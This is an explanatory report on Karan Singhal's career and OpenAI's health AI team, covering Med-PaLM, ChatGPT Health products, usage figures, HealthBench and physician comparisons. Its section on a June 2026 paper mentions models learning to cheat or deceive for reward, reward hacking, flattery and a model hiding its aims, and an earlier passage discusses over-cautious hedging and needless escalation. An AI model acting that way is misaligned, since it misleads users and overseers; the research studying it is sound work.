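# Karan Singhal and the building of OpenAI's health AI team

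## Singhal's move from Google and the team's place within OpenAI

Karan Singhal is an AI researcher who leads the health AI work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and hold conversations. Singhal's job is mainly research. The team trains and tests OpenAI's models so that they handle health questions better, while other executives manage the health products and hospital relationships. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Much of Singhal's work also concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value.

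Singhal earned two computer science degrees at Stanford, co-founded and taught the university's first AI ethics class, and joined Google as a research engineer in September 2019. By the end of 2023, Singhal was a staff research scientist co-leading two teams, according to Stackforce's *Karan Singhal*, a copy of Singhal's career profile. The teams worked on subjects including medical AI and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays with its owners.

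### Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

Singhal became known for Med-PaLM, a version of Google's general-purpose language model PaLM tuned for medicine. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) assembled seven sets of medical questions, from licensing exams to 3,375 commonly searched health questions. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that follows instructions, answered 67.6% of the US exam questions correctly, more than 17 points above the previous best. Its written answers were much weaker, and a panel of clinicians judged only 61.9% of them to be in line with scientific consensus and 29.7% to be potentially harmful. The researchers then tuned the model on a few good example answers to produce Med-PaLM, which scored 92.6% and 5.8% on those two measures, compared with 92.9% and 6.5% for clinicians' answers. They still concluded that Med-PaLM "remains inferior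 to clinicians" overall.

Med-PaLM 2 followed in May 2023, with a newer base model and further medical training. For exam questions, the model also generated 11 draft answers, used them to produce 33 refined ones and selected the most common. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) reported a score of 86.5% in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Physicians who compared pairs of answers to 1,066 consumer questions preferred the model's answers to other physicians' on eight of nine measures. On 240 questions that the team wrote to provoke harmful or biased answers, raters saw a low risk of harm in 90.6% of responses, compared with 79.4% for the first Med-PaLM. The physicians who wrote the comparison answers had unlimited time and reference books, but they were not writing for a particular patient or clinical setting. The researchers said that real-world studies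 were still needed.

According to Google Research's staff profile *Karan Singhal*, Singhal co-proposed and led the project, but Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Vivek Natarajan* names Natarajan as its leader. Singhal shares first authorship of both papers and Natarajan shares senior authorship, so it is fair to call Singhal "a lead researcher" on the project but not "the leader".

The 2023 paper compared Med-PaLM 2 with a base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special medical training and had scored 86.1% on the same exam questions, 0.4 points lower. In a June 2026 interview, Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Karan Singhal on How He’s Driving ChatGPT Health Advancements*, Singhal said that Google had cut its investment in Med-PaLM because AI developers favour general-purpose models. This is a former employee's account of a company that now competes with OpenAI. Singhal gave a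 fuller technical argument in an interview covered by TMTPost's *OpenAI健康板块负责人* ("Head of OpenAI's health division"), a Chinese article of October 2026. It was that a smaller model for medicine alone would soon fall behind the most advanced models, so OpenAI includes specialised medical training in its general models. The close scores in 2023 are consistent with that argument, though one exam benchmark is not enough to settle it.

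### When Singhal moved

Singhal started at OpenAI in April 2024, according to both The Org's *Karan Singhal* and Stackforce. The two probably draw on the same entry by Singhal, so they count as one source, but it is the source closest to the event. The Stackforce profile also includes what reads like an announcement: "I've joined OpenAI and am hiring". Business Insider put his arrival in mid-2024, which looks like a looser date for the same move.

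Business Insider wrote that Singhal "quickly set about building a new team of health researchers". Singhal did not recruit everyone from outside OpenAI. Rahul Arora, a researcher who recalls being "an early member of the Health AI team", joined the company in November 2023, five months before Singhal. It is unclear whether Arora worked on health during those months, so the date does not prove that a health team existed before Singhal arrived. Arora later became first author of HealthBench, the team's test of health answers.

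### From Safety Systems to Personal AGI

In 2024 the team belonged to Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI responsible for making models safe and reliable enough to release. OpenAI's job advert that year, *Research Scientist, Health AI*, placed the work "at the intersection of AI safety research and healthcare applications". It listed standard methods from alignment research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Automated red teaming uses software to search for prompts that draw out bad behaviour. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their human supervisors in some respects. Recruits would try these methods on health data and build code libraries for applying alignment techniques to OpenAI's models in general. The company hoped the techniques would "generalize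 towards safe and beneficial AGI".

Singhal made the same pitch on LinkedIn on 28 October, almost certainly in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why OpenAI is hiring for healthcare jobs* quotes the post without giving the year, but the article also quotes the job listing, whose wording matches the 2024 advert. The post named three aims: to give everyone access to health information, to use health "as a testbed for safety/alignment", and to learn how to release AI in high-stakes fields. An early version of Singhal's homepage has nearly the same list, but describes the testbed as a way to "incentivize alignment research" by developing language models where mistakes have serious consequences.

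By 2026 the team's place within OpenAI had changed. OpenAI advertises a similar job, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Health*, under post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, when developers shape how it responds. The team is now called Health and is part of a larger organization named Personal AGI.

| | 2024 advert | 2026 advert |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the company | Safety Systems | Post-training, within Personal AGI |
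| Stated purpose | Universal access to high-quality medical information | Ensuring that AGI improves health for all humanity |
| Main methods | Human feedback, automated red teaming, scalable oversight | Every stage of model training, plus evaluations |
| What to improve | Safety, reliability, behaviour, knowledge, reasoning | Reasoning, knowledge, reliability, calibration, behaviour |
| Experience wanted | Four or more years in deep learning, especially practical alignment | A strong record in model training, evaluation or biomedical AI |
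| Salary | $295,000 to $440,000 | $295,000 to $555,000 |

The wording of the team's adverts changed along with its place in the company. The 2024 advert uses the words "safety" and "alignment" repeatedly. Apart from the standard paragraph about the company at the end, the 2026 advert mentions safety only once, in a wish for people who "take seriously the responsibility of deploying it safely", and uses "alignment" only to mean agreeing with the mission. It drops scalable oversight and red teaming and adds new capabilities, such as models that make useful predictions from years of a person's health data. Unlike the earlier advert, it also includes a demand for evidence that AI improves "real health outcomes".

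This doesn't necessarily mean the team moved away from safety. Calibration, or how well a model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right, is a safety property in medicine whatever heading it comes under. Post-training is also a sensible place to work on escalation, which means telling a user to see a doctor or seek emergency care when necessary. The 2024 advert already asked recruits to get their methods into core model training, which is easier for a team that sits with the people who do the training. OpenAI also kept the aim of careful deployment. In *Full Stack Software Engineer, Health AI*, a 2026 advert for a product-engineering job, the company still wants to set "a high standard for deploying AI responsibly in high-stakes domains". That job is in a different department, Applied AI Engineering, and the engineer would work with "safety teams" elsewhere in the company.

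In The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Singhal divided the work into three successive phases: laying the foundation, much of which was safety research; adoption, as large numbers of people started using the models for health; and, in 2026, scaling up the impact. The adverts fit that order fairly well. But Singhal was describing the change afterwards, and the adverts could have looked the same if OpenAI had simply come to care more about health as a product.

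The adverts show only that OpenAI once advertised this job as alignment research that used health as its setting, and now advertises it as health research. That is a real change in the work the company asks new researchers to do. The adverts don't show budgets, how many people work on safety, or whether the health team could delay a release in 2024 or can do so now.

### The other health leaders and the AGI Benefits team

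For its first year or so, the research team was the most visible part of OpenAI's health effort. That changed in the summer of 2025, when the company hired two outside executives. Nate Gross, a physician and co-founder of Doximity, a digital platform for medical professionals, took charge of healthcare strategy. Ashley Alexander, a former co-head of product at Instagram, became vice president of health products. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI expands healthcare team* reported that Gross would work with the healthcare industry to see that OpenAI's technology met its needs, while Alexander would oversee products for individuals and healthcare providers. Singhal remained responsible for the models. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, described the same division of work among the three and reported Singhal's remark that the groundwork for the product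 went back about two years, well before either new executive arrived.

According to a third-party summary of an OpenAI Podcast episode, Gross is "head of health" and Singhal leads health AI research. This is closer to the actual division of labour than "head of health AI", the title the press often gives Singhal. There is no reason to assume that Singhal makes the decisions when OpenAI signs up a hospital chain or designs a health app.

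Singhal's research role has meanwhile widened. In the biography on Foresight Institute's *Karan Singhal*, Singhal claims to lead two teams, Health AI and AGI Benefits. The text must date from 2026 or shortly before, since it uses a count of weekly health users that OpenAI published in January 2026. AGI Benefits has two aims beyond medicine: to find out how to make models "broadly and persistently beneficial to humanity", and to spread AI's benefits across other fields. In mid-2026, Fierce Healthcare called Singhal head of "Health AI and Artificial General Intelligence", which is probably a garbled version of the same role. Singhal does not run OpenAI's AGI research.

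The Foresight biography does not mention the testbed for safety described in the adverts, and presents safety as something to improve for people who already use ChatGPT for health. But some of the general research that the health team promised in 2024 may have moved to the second team, AGI Benefits. That team studies what makes a model beneficial in general, which is close to what many researchers call alignment, and Arora now describes the work as "health and value alignment". This is a guess, because OpenAI has published little about the team's size or output.

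Singhal still held the health post in the autumn of 2026: TMTPost used the title on 30 October.

### The products

The team's research reaches the public through the general models behind ChatGPT and through health products that all date from 2026.

- 7 January: ChatGPT Health. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company announced a separate space inside ChatGPT that connects to medical records and to apps such as Apple Health. A small group of early users got access and others could join a waitlist.
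- 8 January: ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals and other care organizations. OpenAI (2026) named eight institutions that were already introducing it, among them Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai.
- 22 April: ChatGPT for Clinicians, a tool for documentation and medical research. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reported that any verified physician, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist could use it free, starting in the United States. The exact date comes from Ophthalmology Times.
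- 23 July: Health in ChatGPT, the wider US launch of the January product, for users aged 18 and over on both free and paid plans. It came a day after the filing of a lawsuit that sought to block it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).
- 16 November: an expansion of ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents that can operate healthcare software, along with improved clinical answers.

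In January OpenAI expected to open the consumer product to all users "in the coming weeks", but the general launch took more than six months and covered only the United States. OpenAI also changed the design so that, with the user's permission, ChatGPT can draw on connected records in any conversation. It made the change because, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health conversations among people with early access took place outside the separate health space. Since people ask health questions throughout ChatGPT, the quality of the answers depends mostly on the general models, the part of the business that Singhal's team works on.

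## Why Singhal says health matters to OpenAI's mission

Singhal gave the fullest explanation of the health work in the February 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Since university, Singhal had believed that AGI would probably arrive within our lifetimes and would matter a great deal. Singhal saw two ways to help, working on AGI's safety or on its benefits, and health seemed the most obvious benefit.

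Singhal divides OpenAI's mission into three parts: build and deploy AGI, prevent harm from it, and bring about its benefits. The third does not follow from the other two, because a company could release a powerful and harmless system that left few people better off. Singhal called health one of the most obvious and tangible ways to deliver benefits. Biology also has many problems that more intelligence might solve. Singhal argued that some past breakthroughs could have come five or ten years earlier if someone had applied more ingenuity to them. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) similarly calls better health "one of the most personal, tangible impacts of AGI".

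This is a good reason for an AI company to work on health, but a weaker reason to put health first, because a benefit that is easy to see may not be the largest. Singhal did not compare health with education or clean energy, for example.

### The three founding aims

The team started with the three aims that Singhal listed in the LinkedIn post, the first of which was wider access to medical expertise. In a later interview covered by TMTPost, Singhal described a patient who waits weeks or months for a specialist, gets 15 minutes, and then remembers six more questions on the way out. Between appointments, people also need help understanding a test result or deciding what to do next. NEJM AI's *OpenAI's Karan Singal on HealthBench and the Future of Medical AI*, a podcast summary, adds that Singhal wants AI to help people advocate for themselves.

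The second aim, using health as a testbed for safety, is explained below. On the early version of his homepage, Singhal described the third, on release in high-stakes fields, as learning to "iteratively deploy better", which means releasing a product in steps and correcting it along the way. He includes partnerships and work with policymakers in this, but thinks people come to trust the technology mainly by using it; hospital executives who have tried it for health questions, for example, are much easier to talk to. The drawback is that users bear some of the risk while the company learns.

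By 2026 Singhal felt these aims were no longer ambitious enough. The team now talks about raising the "floor" and the "ceiling" of human health. TMTPost explains the floor as free or cheap medical intelligence for everyone, and the ceiling as things that were impossible before. Singhal's example of the ceiling is a model that reads ten years of someone's records and conversations and predicts a risk nobody could have predicted before. He says this work is at a very early stage. Nate Gross, who runs OpenAI's healthcare strategy, uses a longer version of the slogan in the podcast *Is ChatGPT Now the World's Largest Health App?*, where he says "raise the floor, sweep the floor, and raise the ceiling".

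The "floor" in the slogan mostly restates the original access aim. The "ceiling" adds a new aim, extending the team's work from answering questions to medical discovery. Safety research is not in the slogan, although the team has continued to do it.

### What the usage figures count

All the figures for health use of ChatGPT come from OpenAI's own analysis of its users' messages. The first detailed figures appeared in January 2026 in *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, OpenAI's report on how Americans use ChatGPT to deal with their healthcare system.

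| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 40 million a day | Users who ask about healthcare on a given day |
| January 2026 | One in four of more than 800 million | Regular users who ask about healthcare in a given week, or about 200 million |
| January 2026 | More than 5% | Share of all ChatGPT messages that are about healthcare |
| 7 January 2026 | More than 230 million a week | People who ask about health or wellness |
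| 18 June 2026 | Billions a week | Health messages, not people |
| 23 July 2026 | More than 300 million a week | People who ask health-related questions |

The July figure of 300 million is the newest, and Singhal was still using it in the interview that TMTPost covered at the end of October. It is about 30% higher than the January figure of 230 million, but OpenAI worded the two counts differently and may not have measured the same thing. The company repeated the 230 million figure in June, five weeks before it announced 300 million, so the June number was probably out of date. The "billions" of messages do not show growth, because OpenAI had already reported billions a week in January.

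With 40 million daily users and about 200 million weekly users, people ask about healthcare on only about 1.4 days a week on average. Health is also a fairly small part of ChatGPT use if it accounts for a little over 5% of messages. That is hard to reconcile with Fierce Healthcare's description of healthcare as OpenAI's "biggest and fastest-growing use case". Singhal claimed only that it was one of the fastest-growing.

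The numbers are good evidence that people want this kind of help, but weaker evidence that they turn to ChatGPT because they can't get care. OpenAI reported that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm. But 62.5% of the day falls outside those hours, or 73% of the week if clinics close at weekends, so most conversations would happen when clinics were shut even if people asked at random times.

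OpenAI's figure for "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, is more relevant. OpenAI counted over 580,000 healthcare messages a week from these areas in the United States. But a state-by-state table in the same report adds up to only about 555,000 for an entire sample month, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Use on this scale also brings responsibility. If ChatGPT harmed one in 10,000 of its 300 million weekly health users, a hypothetical rate, that would be 30,000 people a week. The number of users doesn't show how many people benefit, because it includes those who got dangerous advice as well as those who got excellent advice. To measure benefit, researchers need to compare what happened to users afterwards with what happened to similar people who didn't use ChatGPT.

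### Medicine as a setting for alignment research

Singhal's safety argument starts with a criticism of alignment research around 2024. Much of the most ambitious work used mathematics problems or "toy" settings, meaning artificial tasks simple enough to study. Singhal thought researchers would do better work on a real problem, where they would get more concrete feedback and their employers would have an immediate reason to care about the results.

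A model's mistakes in medicine can hurt people, and trained experts can judge its answers. OpenAI works with about 260 physicians in three groups. Some give informal advice on strategy. A larger group compares the models' answers and looks for failures. The closest advisers work directly with the researchers and turn the whole network's views into tests and training data.

The experts are not always more accurate than the model, though. In 2023, physicians already preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' answers on most measures. If the model is more accurate than a doctor on some point, the doctor may mark its correct answer as wrong, and training on that rating would make the model worse. This is a small, present-day case of the scalable oversight problem. Singhal thinks medicine lets researchers work on the problem now, before AI systems outperform their supervisors more widely.

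Singhal divides the problem in two:

- Rater scaling means finding better ways to draw out the opinions and values of experts or other people. AI can help with this, for example by pointing out possible flaws in an answer before a physician scores it.
- Value oversight means using large amounts of computing power to train a model to hold those values once researchers have them. Singhal includes work on written specifications and "constitutions", which describe how a model should behave.

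Rater scaling matters because a principle such as "do no harm" is too general to determine what a model should do in most situations. Doctors also disagree. Singhal told the interviewer in TMTPost's article that five doctors might give eight different answers to the same question. The team therefore collects many doctors' judgments about specific cases instead of relying on a few people to write all the rules.

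Singhal said value oversight has come to look like ordinary post-training. One reason to think it can work is that judging an answer tends to be easier than producing a good one. A model can even monitor itself fairly well, especially when the monitor can read the model's reasoning. But he acknowledged that researchers don't fully understand how this will scale, particularly when a weaker, trusted model has to help align a stronger one.

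This work led the team to study personas, the consistent characters a model can take on. As models see more of a patient's records and take more actions, nobody can write a rule for every situation. Singhal thinks the most important question in the very long term is whether a model is the kind that would do the right thing for the person it is helping. The team wants to bring out the good parts of a persona without the bad ones. For instance, it might want a doctor's skill at handling uncertainty without a tendency to be too cautious when the medical evidence is unclear.

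The argument is a persuasive reason to do some alignment research in medicine, but it has two limits. Physicians' ratings are opinions about written answers and don't measure what happened to a patient. Also, a method that works well for a model that knows more than a doctor about a particular drug could fail for one that deliberately hides its aims, because the two pose different problems.

### Whether the research carried over beyond health

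The best test so far was published in June 2026. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on realistic situations that called for good behaviour. Singhal is the last-named author and one of the paper's two contacts. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for behaviour researchers want, but it can also teach the model to cheat or deceive if that earns the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations would improve behaviour in others.

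The traits they trained included truthfulness, fairness, concern for human well-being and corrigibility (accepting human correction). The situations came from healthcare, education, science, law and engineering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, these examples made up only a small share of the training data, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Some of these measured deception, flattery and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to get a high score).

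In an experiment directly relevant to Singhal's argument, the researchers limited the good-behaviour training to health conversations and then tested the model on other subjects. It still improved on tests of misalignment, deception and reward hacking, according to OpenAI posts copied by Sulat, a website that lists AI models. In further tests, hostile prompts were less effective at steering the trained model towards harmful behaviour. Early signs suggested it was also harder to make harmful through further training.

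This supports the claim that alignment work in health can help elsewhere, but it doesn't show that health is a better place to do the work than law or education. OpenAI also chose the traits, trained the model and ran the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their list of traits is not a complete account of alignment. They also warn that research on fixing a persona firmly in a model could also do harm, because an undesirable persona could become locked in.

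### The commercial motive

Some coverage of OpenAI's health work has focused on business. Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice* presented the January usage figures as part of OpenAI's attempt to become a bigger player in healthcare, which requires regulators' cooperation. That reading is fair, since the report containing those figures also includes several policy requests. OpenAI asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, for a clearer route to approval for consumer AI devices. It argued that companies should not have to supply data on every possible disease. It also wanted new guidance on when AI tools that support doctors count as medical devices.

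Goldman described ChatGPT Health as part of a pattern of specialised products built on OpenAI's general models, including a study tool that competes with Google's. OpenAI also has a sales team for ChatGPT for Healthcare.

Singhal's reasons may still be sincere. Getting more people to use ChatGPT for health serves both the mission and the business, so the products alone can't show which matters more to the company. Decisions in which OpenAI gave up revenue or data are more useful evidence. In February, Singhal defended three: free access, no advertising, and no training on connected health data.

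### Free access, advertising and privacy

In a February interview, Singhal recommended reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, over instant ones for health questions. He said everyone in ChatGPT Health would get a reasoning model free and without usage limits. When the product launched more widely in July, OpenAI still offered free access, but it gave free users GPT-5.5 Instant and kept GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest health model, for paying customers.

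OpenAI says its free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, has improved. On the company's most challenging health tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models at the time. But in June OpenAI described free access to the model as "subject to limits", and it did not promise unlimited use in its July announcement.

Singhal said that ads were not coming to ChatGPT Health and that OpenAI had no plans for them "right now". Under the July promise, OpenAI will not use connected medical records, Apple Health data or conversations that draw on them to target ads. The promise doesn't rule out showing ads, and it doesn't cover someone who types in their symptoms without connecting any records.

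OpenAI has kept its commitment not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products, on connected data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, this applies whatever training setting the user has chosen. Singhal's reasons for the policy were that the models were already good without this data and that people would be more willing to use the product if they didn't have to trade privacy for usefulness. He also accepted that more data would always help the models.

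In January, OpenAI promised not to train on any conversation in the separate health space, and it planned to have ChatGPT suggest that people move their health questions there. Since July, however, OpenAI has automatically excluded only conversations that use connected data from training. For other health conversations, it follows the user's ordinary training setting.

The biggest change is that the July redesign ended the separation between health information and other chats. OpenAI had originally promised that this information would "never flow back" into other chats, and Singhal repeated the point in February. ChatGPT now asks for permission each time by default, but users can choose to allow access permanently. This consent system is more convenient than a fixed barrier but requires more from users. If someone disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but details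 already in the person's chats remain until they delete those chats.

Privacy advocates have a more basic objection. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that the United States has no general privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers groups such as healthcare providers and insurers, so companies like OpenAI largely set their own rules for consumer data. Courts and government agencies may also be able to demand health conversations, which could be especially serious for people seeking reproductive or gender-affirming care. Axios noted that news organizations suing OpenAI over copyright had already obtained millions of ChatGPT logs, including temporary chats that OpenAI was supposed to delete after 30 days. SiliconANGLE reported that the lawsuit filed the day before the July launch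 also includes an invasion-of-privacy claim.

OpenAI replies that it adds extra encryption for connected health data and lets users decide what to share. Singhal also argued that the existing medical system is a poor benchmark, because HIPAA allows records to go places patients never agreed to, while patients struggle to get copies. That is a reasonable criticism of HIPAA, but it doesn't answer the concern about courts. Encryption helps against thieves, but OpenAI must be able to decrypt the data for ChatGPT to use it, so a court could still order the company to hand it over. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a legal privilege to protect sensitive health information, which would address that problem more directly.

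## The team's safety and accuracy priorities and its tests on written cases

In a 2024 talk for the American Medical Informatics Association, Singhal ranked tests of medical AI in four levels. Multiple-choice exams are the least realistic, followed by human ratings of open-ended answers, offline tests in which people judge a model's work on real tasks, and studies inside live care. He argued that the field relied too heavily on exams. Med-PaLM's results came from the two lowest levels. Most of what OpenAI has published since about its own models falls around the middle of the scale, because the conversations look realistic but no patient acts on the answers.

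### What the team wants from an answer

Singhal's February 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution and OpenAI's own account of its health tests give much the same priorities:

- The facts should be correct.
- The model should escalate when someone needs care, without alarmist advice that makes people anxious and fills clinics with patients who don't need to be there.
- It should be honest about uncertainty. If a patient has three to five possible treatments, a doctor may describe only one for simplicity, whereas a model can set out all of them and say how limited the evidence is.
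- It should ask for missing information. Singhal said that early versions of ChatGPT almost never asked follow-up questions about health.
- The answer should fit the user and the country. The same cough means something different where tuberculosis is common.
- It should be reliable, so that asking the same question again doesn't produce a much worse answer.

Some of these priorities conflict. A model would never miss an emergency if it sent everyone to the emergency department, and it would never be overconfident if it hedged every sentence. A useful test therefore has to penalise unnecessary emergency referrals and excessive hedging as well as missed emergencies and overconfidence.

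### Physicians instead of a rulebook

The team applies these priorities by relying on its physicians' judgments of particular cases, although Singhal acknowledged that a specification written by a few people would be easy to explain and understand.

The physicians work in 60 countries and cover 26 specialties. OpenAI says they had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026, up from the 600,000 it reported in January. Before ChatGPT for Healthcare launched, physicians from the network spent six months trying to make it fail, in nine rounds.

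The doctors in the network influence both the tests and the training data, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model trained on their preferences will probably do well on checklists they wrote, even if other doctors would disagree with those checklists.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. Each ends with a user message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists emergency referrals, asking for context, global health and tasks with health data among the benchmark's seven themes. Singhal said global health was the largest.

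Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, as TechRound explained. OpenAI scores an answer by adding the points for every criterion it meets, including the negative ones, and dividing by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations and must be between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. An invented checklist might have three criteria:

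- +10 if the answer tells the parent to get urgent medical care
- +5 if it asks how the baby is feeding and breathing
- −8 if it recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for children

An answer can earn at most 15 points. One that sends the baby to a doctor and asks the questions scores 15/15, or 1. One that sends the baby to a doctor but also recommends aspirin scores (10 − 8)/15, or about 0.13. One that only asks the questions scores 5/15, or 0.33, although it never tells the parent to seek help. The ranking of the last two depends on the weights physicians chose, and a single average doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes.

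OpenAI also published two smaller versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that several physicians reviewed and a majority considered relevant to the conversation, so it suits uses where trust in the criteria matters most. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations, according to TechRound. The team picked high-quality examples on which models from several companies had done worst.

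### Calibration and worst-of-N

Researchers used to measure calibration with multiple-choice questions. They checked, for example, whether answers a model gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. The interviewer reminded Singhal of a well-known graph showing that GPT-4 was much better calibrated before post-training than after. This matters for the health team because it now works within post-training.

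Singhal said that the problem had become harder to measure, because health answers are longer than a single letter and reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. He didn't say that OpenAI had solved it. HealthBench offers two partial substitutes. Some of its criteria check whether an answer expresses uncertainty properly, and the team asks models the same question many times to see how much the quality of the answers varies.

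Worst-of-N is the lowest score from those repeated attempts. One model might answer a question five times and score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20, while another scores 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.65. The first has the better average, 0.71 against 0.68, but its worst-of-5 is 0.20, compared with 0.65 for the second. A patient who asks once can't know which of the five answers they got, so the second model may be the safer choice.

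According to Singhal, the worst performance of o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model in spring 2025, was far better than the best performance of the older GPT-4o. That is good evidence that o3 is more reliable, but it is little evidence about calibration, because a model can be perfectly consistent while giving the same wrong answer 20 times with complete confidence.

### Scores over time and the problem of self-grading

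In the HealthBench paper, Arora and colleagues reported overall scores of 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3. In February 2026 Singhal said that GPT-4o had scored "literally zero" on HealthBench Hard and that OpenAI's best models had since reached about 40%, with competitors' models in the 20% range.

The rise from 0% to 40% is less dramatic than it sounds. Singhal acknowledged that GPT-4o scored so low partly because of how the team chose the examples. A model can also score zero despite getting some things right, because penalties can cancel the points it earns. The top score on the Hard version was already 32% when OpenAI released it, so the best result improved by only about eight points in the following nine months.

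Outside experts liked much of the design. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quoted Nigam Shah, who works on MedHELM, a separate medical benchmark. He called physician-written criteria "a very good way" to evaluate answers and welcomed the decision to publish the data.

The grading is more contentious. Physicians can't check tens of thousands of criteria for every new model, so OpenAI uses its own GPT-4.1 model to decide which criteria each answer meets. The team compared this grader's decisions with physicians' decisions, and Singhal said it did better than the average physician. But when physicians disagree with each other, matching their decisions better than a typical physician does is a fairly modest standard.

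Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, warned that AI grading "may hide errors shared by both model and grader" in OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care*, a syndicated news story. The danger is small for a criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", which anyone can check by reading, but greater when the grader needs medical knowledge to tell whether a statement is accurate. Nadkarni wanted wider human review and separate results for different groups of patients before anyone used HealthBench to support claims about safety.

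HealthBench also tests only part of what the products do. *MoveBench* (2026), which introduced a test of AI fitness coaching, criticised medical benchmarks in general for treating models as sources of information or diagnostic reasoning instead of testing whether they can guide someone over time. Singhal accepts that HealthBench doesn't capture images or voice well, but he said the team could defend the claim that if a model's score rises and people use it, their health will improve. That claim is plausible, but no written test can establish it.

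### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder test of how well models answer clinicians' questions. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system that its developers tested on the benchmark, reports that OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries to 525 cases. The cases cover consultations about care, documentation and medical research, and some are deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

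The scoring is also meant to adjust for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a checklist's criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses HealthBench Professional as part of a larger test, notes that length can influence automated grading and reports the length-adjusted score.

OpenAI asked physicians to answer the same cases with unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gave these results:

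| Who or what answered | Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
| Physicians | – | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.1 |

The biggest improvement came from the product around the model. GPT-5.4 scored almost 11 points higher when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 added less than two points. On its own, GPT-5.4 was about one point ahead of Anthropic's model.

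The physicians' answers earned less than half of the available points, but that doesn't mean they got 56% of the cases wrong. They could have lost points by making mistakes or by leaving out details that a busy colleague wouldn't need. The score alone doesn't distinguish between the two, so "outperforms doctors" is accurate for this checklist but hard to extend to clinical work.

### The June 2026 comparison with physicians

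OpenAI then ran a comparison graded by physicians instead of an AI grader. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and the internet but without AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing these answers with those of several models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians and the older models for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* gives the model's highest score in any category as 89.9%.

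The panel also checked for specific failures and found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than the physicians to miss a warning sign or a needed referral, ignore local conditions, or leave out a necessary question. Avoiding these failures is close to the team's stated priorities, and checking for them makes the result more informative than a general preference would be.

Bhargav Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in medicine, argued that if doctors with unlimited time and good resources lose to a model, the raters are probably rewarding communication instead of clinical reasoning. A fluent answer can rest on bad reasoning, and a patient who reads a clear explanation may be less likely to check it.

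Patel's main evidence was *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 models. As Peter Attia's *Clinical performance of AI models* explains, the researchers took each model through a case in stages, from the list of possible diagnoses to tests and treatment. Medical students marked the answers against a standard manual. The models failed 80–100% of the time at listing the possible diagnoses, but only 9–39% of the time at naming the final one.

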